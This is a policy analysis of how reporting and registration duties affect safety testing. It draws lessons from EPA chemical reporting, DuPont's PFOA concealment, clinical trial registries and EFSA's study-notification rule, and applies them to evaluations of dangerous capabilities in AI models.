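The closest existing duty is section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act. A company that obtains information which "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk must tell the EPA immediately, even if the evidence isn't conclusive. According to EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), a company that finds a significant increase in tumours in laboratory animals should not first try to explain it away with other evidence. Companies must report serious effects even if the chemical is still experimental and they think nobody is exposed to it.

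This duty did not end testing. The EPA has received over 20,000 of these reports since 1977, according to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*. It posted 481 in 2017 alone, according to The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (2021). But some of the reports concern injured or dead workers rather than planned tests, and nobody knows how many tests companies would have run without the duty.

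Companies left many chemicals untested. In the law's early years, about half of the notices for new chemicals contained no toxicity data, because companies had to submit the data they had but didn't have to produce any. *Industry to Test 2,800 Major Chemicals for Health, Environmental Effects*, from the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund, describes the group's 1997 study, which found that most high-volume chemicals lacked even basic screening tests in the public record. The reporting duty may have contributed to these gaps, but a simpler explanation is that tests cost money and the law usually didn't require them.

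In about 1990, some chemical companies complained that very high penalties discouraged them from searching their files for old studies that they should have reported. They had an obvious interest in lower fines, and the EPA denied that it had changed its interpretation of the law. Even so, in February 1991 the EPA offered companies a one-time deal. A company that audited its files would pay $15,000 for each late study of effects in people and $6,000 for any other late study, up to a total of $1 million, and would face no further penalty for reporting those studies late.

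These terms were generous, since the normal maximum penalty was $25,000 for each day of delay. After 167 animal studies, a company reached the cap and could submit any others at no further charge. But an executive had to certify that the audit was complete, and the EPA could still impose the normal penalties for any study that a company had wrongly held back. The agency also warned companies outside the programme that it would actively pursue violations.

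A later case suggests that capping fines leads companies to disclose hidden results. EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results* describes a settlement in which Hewlett-Packard agreed to audit its facilities, with its total liability for the audit capped at $600,000. The company submitted nine substantial-risk reports, each of which could otherwise have led to a million-dollar case. But both the amnesty and this settlement concerned information that companies already had, so they are better evidence about disclosure than about new testing.

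### DuPont and the cost of concealment

DuPont's handling of PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, is an example of a company running a test and not disclosing the result. In 1981 DuPont studied pregnant workers and their babies and obtained the first direct evidence that PFOA crosses the human placenta. When the EPA asked in 1997 for the known toxicological information about PFOA, DuPont omitted this study. The agency learned of it only in March 2001, from Robert Bilott, a lawyer involved in a class action over polluted drinking water.

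In its memo on the settlement, the EPA calculated that daily fines for this one violation could theoretically reach $183.8 million. DuPont was ready to argue that the omission was less serious because the study only confirmed animal data it had already submitted. If a judge had agreed, the maximum would have been about $6.1 million. In 2005 DuPont settled all eight of the agency's claims for $10.25 million, plus $6.25 million for scientific and educational programmes, according to ENR's *DuPont to Pay $10-Million Penalty in Settlement With EPA*. The EPA called this by far the largest civil administrative penalty in its history. The $10.25 million comes to about $1,400 for each of the 7,204 days between the study and its discovery.

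DuPont tested in 1981 even though the duty to report was already in force. The company apparently didn't expect anyone to find out, and the agency didn't for almost 20 years. A duty that a company can safely ignore does little to discourage testing or to inform the regulator.

The 1991 amnesty also weakened part of the EPA's case against DuPont. The company had found PFOA in homes near its factory at levels above its own drinking-water guideline. It claimed that the audit programme had waived enforcement for such reports, and the judge had "great difficulty making sense" of the programme's documents. The EPA therefore gave up any claim to penalties on this point for the period after 1996.

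### Four ways to keep developers testing

The most direct remedy is to require a minimum set of tests. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, it should also make them disclose everything. But regulators know too little to write perfect requirements. American rules made bicycle manufacturers test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and made mattress manufacturers test for fire resistance but not toxic smoke. A law that required OpenAI's 60 biology questions would have similar gaps, and a developer could still run them with weak elicitation. It would be better to require a serious test for each listed hazard, let the developer choose the method, and have someone competent review the effort.

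Ordering tests one at a time is too slow. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991) found that in 15 years the EPA had received required test results for only 22 chemicals. It had assessed 13 of them and judged three dangerous, but had not acted on those three. A general deadline drew a much faster response. In 1998 the agency gave companies 13 months to volunteer their high-volume chemicals for testing and said it would order tests on the rest. EDF's *Companies Volunteer Early to Fill Key Data Gaps on Over 1,100 Chemicals* reports that over 190 companies had promised data on more than 1,100 chemicals before the deadline. These were promises rather than finished tests, but they covered far more chemicals than the earlier orders had.

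Registered plans restore testing in the third row of the example by making a failure to test visible, but only if someone compares the plans with an outside list of hazards and the developer is penalized for gaps. Otherwise, registration could discourage tests, as Dahm and colleagues warn, because a developer could no longer run one quietly and withhold the result. One possible penalty is to treat an untested model as dangerous, so that a developer with no chemistry results must use the safeguards it would need for a model that had failed. This would write Grossman's rule about unlabelled boxes into law.

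Legal protection for developers who report promptly reduces the cost of disclosure. If it cut that cost from 8 to 5, the expected gain from testing would be 1.5 and the developer would test. Confidential reporting also lowers the cost by reducing bad publicity. But legal protection cannot and should not remove the cost of delaying a dangerous model.

The protection should cover fines for what the developer reports, but not liability for harm its model later causes. Liability for harm makes early discovery more valuable. If finding the problem were worth 12 instead of 10, the developer would gain 1.2 from testing and would go ahead. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, a firm that always pays for the harm its product causes has the same incentive to investigate with or without a disclosure duty, because its customers expect full compensation and don't need to know the risk. This works less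 well for AI, since the damage from a catastrophe could exceed everything the developer owns.

Penalties for concealment are necessary, but on their own they can discourage testing further. Suppose a developer that hides a problem has a 5% chance of getting caught. A fine of 40 costs it 2 on average, less than the 8 it would pay for disclosing, so it will test and hide the result, much as DuPont did. If the fine rises to 200, the expected cost is 10 and disclosing becomes cheaper than hiding, but the gain from testing falls to 0.6, so the developer stops testing. A legislature that raises fines for concealment therefore also needs to require tests or make reporting cheaper.

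The most promising combination is a required test for each hazard, protection for developers that report promptly, and large penalties for those that hide results. The 1991 audit combined the last two. An AI law would have to define the protection much more clearly than the EPA did.

### Evidence from AI developers

There is almost no direct evidence on whether reporting duties make AI developers test less. No developer is publicly known to have dropped a test for this reason, but one that did would be unlikely to announce it.

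OpenAI tested Astra extensively and warned about its cyber capability in August 2026, when California's law was already in force and OpenAI had signed the European code. Those duties evidently didn't stop it from testing. This is only weak evidence about a full reporting duty, because California requires just a summary, which is much less damaging for a developer to disclose than a complete set of bad results.

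Gaps in current testing are also hard to interpret. For example, the lack of published human uplift trials may be because they are expensive, not because developers fear disclosure. Developers also have their own strong reasons to test, since they need the results to choose safeguards and keep the promises in their frameworks. The benefit of finding a problem early may therefore outweigh the burden of reporting it.

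Better evidence would require a count of the tests run before a full duty began and some measure of how thorough they were. Developers' computing records could supply much of this. A legislature considering such a duty could start by requiring developers to keep those records, so that a later fall in testing would be visible.

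## Has registration worked in other fields?

There is no before-and-after evidence on registration in AI, but there is in medicine. Researchers have registered clinical trials, which test treatments on people, in large numbers since 2005, and others have checked what they later reported. Food safety, psychology and machine learning have also tried registration, but there is less evidence on how well it worked. In general, a register makes missing tests easier to find, but it changes what people report mainly when someone compares the results with the plans and the people who registered have something to lose.

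### Antidepressant trials that never appeared

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a company seeking approval for a new drug to submit the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials. The FDA therefore has a nearly complete set of results, and in 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues used it to check what medical journals had published about 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with over 12,000 patients.

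FDA reviewers judged 38 of these trials positive, and journals published 37 of the 38. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were unpublished and another 11 were published in articles that made them look positive, according to a review, *Reporting bias in medical research*. In the published articles, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared successful, compared with 38 of 74 (51%) in the FDA's files. The articles also exaggerated the drugs' effect by 32%.

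Doctors were misled even though the regulator had the full results all along. A duty to report AI evaluations to a regulator in confidence could leave the public misled in the same way.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013, when registration had become common. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%, up from about a tenth). They had also exaggerated the drugs' effect half as much as they had for the older drugs.

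Their list of trials allows a rough test of registration itself. Eight of the 15 negative trials have a number in a public registry, and all eight were published in a journal, six of them accurately. Only one of the seven without a number was published. This is consistent with registration making a trial harder to leave unpublished. But five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so the difference may have more to do with that drug's history than with registration.

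The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 required researchers to register many American trials and post their results on the government's registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compares trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs before and after the law. Of the 29 trials without a positive result before the law, 10 went unpublished and journals published 7 with a misleading interpretation. There were only 6 such trials after the law, and journals published all of them, one with a misleading interpretation.

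Six trials are too few to establish much, but a larger study of high-risk heart devices found a similar change. *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials* reports that the share of trials published in a journal rose from 58% to 85% after the law. Both studies cover only products that the FDA approved, so they don't show what happened to trials of products that companies abandoned.

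### Large heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

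None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, and all the later ones had. Registration requires researchers to name their main measure, so they can't easily promote whichever measure looks best. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to present that as their main result, they could have claimed success in about half of the later trials, which is close to the rate among the earlier trials.

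Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations:

- **Tougher comparisons.** Later trials might have tested drugs against effective treatments instead of placebos. They didn't, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo.
- **Less industry money.** Companies had contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, so a loss of industry influence is an unlikely cause.
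- **Worse drugs.** Fewer promising heart drugs were in development after 2000. But most of these trials tested treatments that other researchers had already studied.
- **Better ordinary care.** Patients in the comparison groups were getting better treatment by then, which leaves less room for improvement. Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could explain some of the fall.
- **Closer supervision.** The institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

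The study can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show causation.

Another reason for caution is that 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Most were therefore probably under way before anyone could register them there. Registering late could still stop researchers from changing the main measure after seeing the results, but it couldn't have affected the trial's design.

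### Switched outcomes

Researchers who register a trial can still report outcomes other than the ones they planned. An outcome is something a trial measures, such as deaths or blood pressure. Outcome switching means dropping a planned outcome or adding a new one without telling readers.

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked for undisclosed changes to planned outcomes in five leading medical journals, all of which had endorsed a reporting standard that forbids such changes. They compared 67 trials published between October 2015 and January 2016 with their registry entries or protocols. According to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, the trial researchers had left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without disclosing it. Those totals include both main and minor outcomes, and many of the changes may not have mattered to patients.

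The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials it judged misreported, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Goldacre and colleagues also analysed replies from the trials' researchers, some of whom defended choosing outcomes after a trial had begun.

Registration had made outcome switching detectable but hadn't stopped it. The plans were available, so anyone could have made these comparisons, but the journals' editors and reviewers evidently hadn't made them or hadn't insisted on corrections.

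Posted results have a similar problem. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) looked at late-stage trials in high-impact journals and found that 74% had at least one discrepancy between the results in the registry and those in the article, though some of these may be harmless. An article can also mislead when its numbers are right. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* found 15 antidepressant trials whose articles correctly reported a negative result, but five of those articles still concluded in the abstract that the treatment worked.

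### A reporting law without fines

The 2007 law generally gives researchers a year after a trial's completion to post its results and lets the FDA fine those who don't. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that, of 4,209 trials due to report, 41% had results posted on time and 64% had results posted at all.

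The figures have probably improved since then. The FDA (2026) estimates that 29.6% of trials that are past their deadline and very likely covered by the law have no results in the registry. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026), from a group that campaigns for trial results to be public, cites an independent tracker's estimate of 21.5%. It attributes the gap to a badly written law, because FDA staff have to search each trial's files to work out whether the law applies. The law doesn't apply to most registered studies. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* lists the exclusions, which include the earliest drug trials and feasibility studies of devices.

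Enforcement has been very light. As of April, the FDA had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021 (Wicks and Clissold, 2026, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*). The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page, which lists the formal notices and any fines, showed no fines for those eight. In October, the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

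The maximum fine is $10,000 a day, and the independent tracker estimates that the FDA could have collected more than $120 billion, according to *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, an Undark article reposted by The Good Men Project. Campaigners petitioned the FDA to start imposing fines. The FDA refused, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish its preliminary notices, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

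On March 30, 2026, the FDA emailed reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results. Some people wanted fines instead, and Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania told the New York Times that the agency should "just drop the hammer". TranspariMED expects the emails to bring in hundreds of missing results, based on the response to similar reminders in Europe.

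People disagree about why the results are missing. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers who write about FDA rules, think most failures to report have more mundane causes, such as staff leaving or nobody knowing whose job it was to report. DeVito and colleagues' data fit this explanation fairly well, since sponsors that ran many trials complied far more often than those that ran few. That is mildly encouraging for AI, where a handful of large companies would do most of the reporting. However, a fine that nobody imposes would do little to deter a company that wants to hide one bad result.

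### Europe's rule on food safety studies

The closest regulatory parallel to registering AI tests is in European food law. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses products such as pesticides, additives and genetically modified crops, and relies heavily on studies that applicants pay for. A company could commission three studies and submit only the two with the most favorable results. After a public dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate, the EU passed a law in 2019 to make this harder, which has applied since March 27, 2021.

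A company that commissions a study to support an application must notify the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) of the study's title and scope, the laboratory, and the start and planned end dates. EFSA expects the notice before the study begins. Laboratories in the EU must separately notify EFSA of the same studies, so hiding a study done there would require both the company and the laboratory to break the rule.

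When an application arrives, EFSA compares it with the notices. If the company relies on a study it never notified, or leaves out one it did, and has no valid justification, the application is inadmissible. The company can fix the problem and resubmit, but EFSA then waits six months before starting its assessment. If EFSA discovers during the assessment that a notified study is incomplete, it can suspend the assessment deadline.

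Suppose a company commissions a feeding study without notifying EFSA, hoping to hide it if the rats get sick. If the rats stay healthy, the company can't use the study without a delay. It therefore has to decide whether to notify before it knows the result, when it has the least reason to hide anything. EFSA also doesn't have to sue anyone or prove bad faith, because the company needs the application to proceed.

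The rule has gaps. A company can use a laboratory outside the EU, and these laboratories usually have no duty of their own to notify. EFSA publishes the notices only once it has received an application, so the public may never hear about studies of a product the company drops. The notice doesn't include a pass mark or a plan for the analysis, so it would reveal a missing study but not a change in which outcome the company reports. Leaving these out matters less in toxicology, where many studies follow standard international methods, than it would in AI.

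The penalty is also much the same for a company that cheats and one that fills in a form wrongly, apart from the allowance for valid justifications. No one knows yet whether the rule has changed what companies submit. Nobody appears to have made a comparison like Turner's, and no major court ruling seems to address how strictly EFSA may apply the delay. The law required the Commission to check by March 2025 whether laboratories were complying, but such checks can't measure how many unfavorable studies companies used to leave out.

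### Psychology and machine learning

Some psychology journals go further than registration with a format called a Registered Report. Reviewers assess a study's question and methods before anyone knows the result. If they approve, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary psychology articles. Of the ordinary articles, 96% supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the Registered Reports.

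The format does not explain all of this gap. More than half of the Registered Reports repeated earlier studies, often ones that people already doubted, and researchers may choose the format when they are unsure what they will find. Still, only half of the Registered Reports that tested something new supported the hypothesis, which makes it hard to believe that psychologists using the standard format predict their results correctly 96% of the time.

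Ordinary registration looks much weaker. Claesen and colleagues (2021) examined 27 studies that had earned pre-registration badges from the journal *Psychological Science*. Only two followed their plans completely, one disclosed all its departures, and nine disclosed none. Van den Akker and colleagues (2024) compared 193 registered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones and found no fewer positive results among the registered studies. The registered studies tended to have larger samples, though, so planning may have improved the research even though it didn't visibly reduce selective reporting.

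The comparison suggests that the review and the promise to publish have more effect than the time stamp, though none of these researchers randomly assigned studies to one system or the other.

Machine learning has tried a similar format on a small scale. At workshops held with the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and 2021, researchers submitted a method and a list of planned experiments without results. Reviewers chose which proposals to accept, and the researchers then ran the experiments and wrote them up. The workshops showed that the format is possible in a fast-moving field, but they provide almost no evidence about whether registration changes results, because they had no comparison group and the participants were volunteers. The field's big conferences did not make registration a condition of publication.

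*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman et al., 2023) proposed a short template and tried it with machine-learning researchers. The template was meant partly to prevent accidental reuse of test data, which can make a model look better than it is. The study was qualitative, so it can't show how often pre-registration prevents this.

### What made registers effective

People register when they can't avoid it. ClinicalTrials.gov had existed for five years when the editors of leading medical journals began refusing unregistered trials. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) reported that the number of registered trials rose from 13,153 to 22,714 between May and October 2005. Researchers registered without the threat of a fine because they needed to publish.

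| System | What people lose if they don't comply | Who compares plans with results | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug approval | The approval | FDA reviewers | The FDA saw negative antidepressant trials that journals never published |
| Medical journals' registration rule | Publication in leading journals | Usually nobody, until outsiders did | Registrations rose by 73% in five months, but outcome switching continued |
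| US law on posting results | Up to $10,000 a day in theory, apparently nothing so far | The FDA, case by case | 20–30% of results still missing |
| EFSA's notification rule | At least six months | EFSA staff | No good measurement yet |
| Registered Reports | Publication | Reviewers, before and after the study | 44% positive results, against 96% in ordinary articles |

Approval also seems to make companies more likely to post results. Companies posted results for all 41 trials in the study of psychiatric and neurological drugs approved under the 2007 law, and for 84% of the heart-device trials, both above the overall rate. But companies with an approved product also have better news to share and more staff to post it, so this comparison probably overstates the effect of approval.

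The step most often missing from registers is comparing published results with the registered plans. It took an outside team to find the switched outcomes in five of the world's best-resourced medical journals. An AI register that only stored plans would probably have the same problem, especially if the plans were sealed and outsiders couldn't make the comparison.

The evidence on penalties is weak because hardly anyone has imposed them. There is no record of the American fine being used, and no published measure of the European delay's effect. But a delay is easier to apply than a fine, since the agency only has to leave an application unopened. Enforcing the American law depends on staff examining each case, and staff never examine most cases.

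### Where AI testing differs

AI developers mostly don't need permission to release a model, so a regulator can't enforce registration by refusing to consider an application. A legislature would have to create another consequence for not registering. If regulators gave full weight to good results only from registered tests, developers would have to decide whether to register a test before they knew whether they would need its results, as EFSA's applicants do.

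The deadlines would also have to be much shorter. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after Astra. Under the American rule for trials, the results of Astra's tests might not have been due for almost another ten months. EFSA's penalty, a six-month wait, would last longer than the gap between the two models. Developers would take that seriously, but it would be far too harsh for a wrong date on a form. A delay of two or three weeks might be enough.

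A registry entry for a drug trial can identify the drug by name because the molecule stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy. An entry for an AI test also has to specify the version of the model and its safeguards, since both keep changing.

Drug trials are also far harder to keep secret than AI tests. A large trial needs patients, hospitals, an ethics committee and usually millions of dollars, so many people outside the company know about it. A developer can run a multiple-choice test overnight on its own computers without anyone outside knowing. A rule like EFSA's separate duty on laboratories could partly solve this by requiring outside evaluators such as SecureBio to notify the regulator of every test that a developer commissions, but it wouldn't cover tests the developer runs itself.

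When tests are easy to run, there can also be too many to check. A trial usually has one main outcome and perhaps a dozen minor ones, yet checking 67 trials was a substantial project. A developer may run thousands of evaluations on interim checkpoints, and registering each of them would make the important plans hard to find. It makes more sense to register only the tests the developer intends to rely on and to log the rest.

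The most important difference between drug trials and AI evaluations is the result the tester hopes for. A drug company wants its trial to show an effect, so selective reporting makes drugs look more effective, whereas a developer testing for dangerous capabilities usually hopes to find none, so selective reporting makes models look safer. Kaplan and Irvin found that a smaller share of trials showed a benefit after registration was required, but if registration works in AI, the share of tests with alarming results should rise.

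This difference also removes a protection that medicine has automatically. A company that wants to prove its drug works has a good reason to run a careful trial with plenty of patients, because a small or sloppy one will probably miss the benefit. In a test for dangerous capabilities, sloppiness helps the developer because it makes the test more likely to miss them. The developer could register a plan for a weak test and follow it exactly.

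Medicine faces this problem in non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If patients in both groups forget their pills, the two drugs will look alike even if one is useless. Regulators therefore want evidence that the trial could have detected a real difference, often from earlier trials in which the existing drug clearly beat a placebo. The counterpart in AI is Kaur's positive control, a run of the same test on a model known to have the capability. An AI register would need to require that evidence in the plan, which most trial registries have never had to do.
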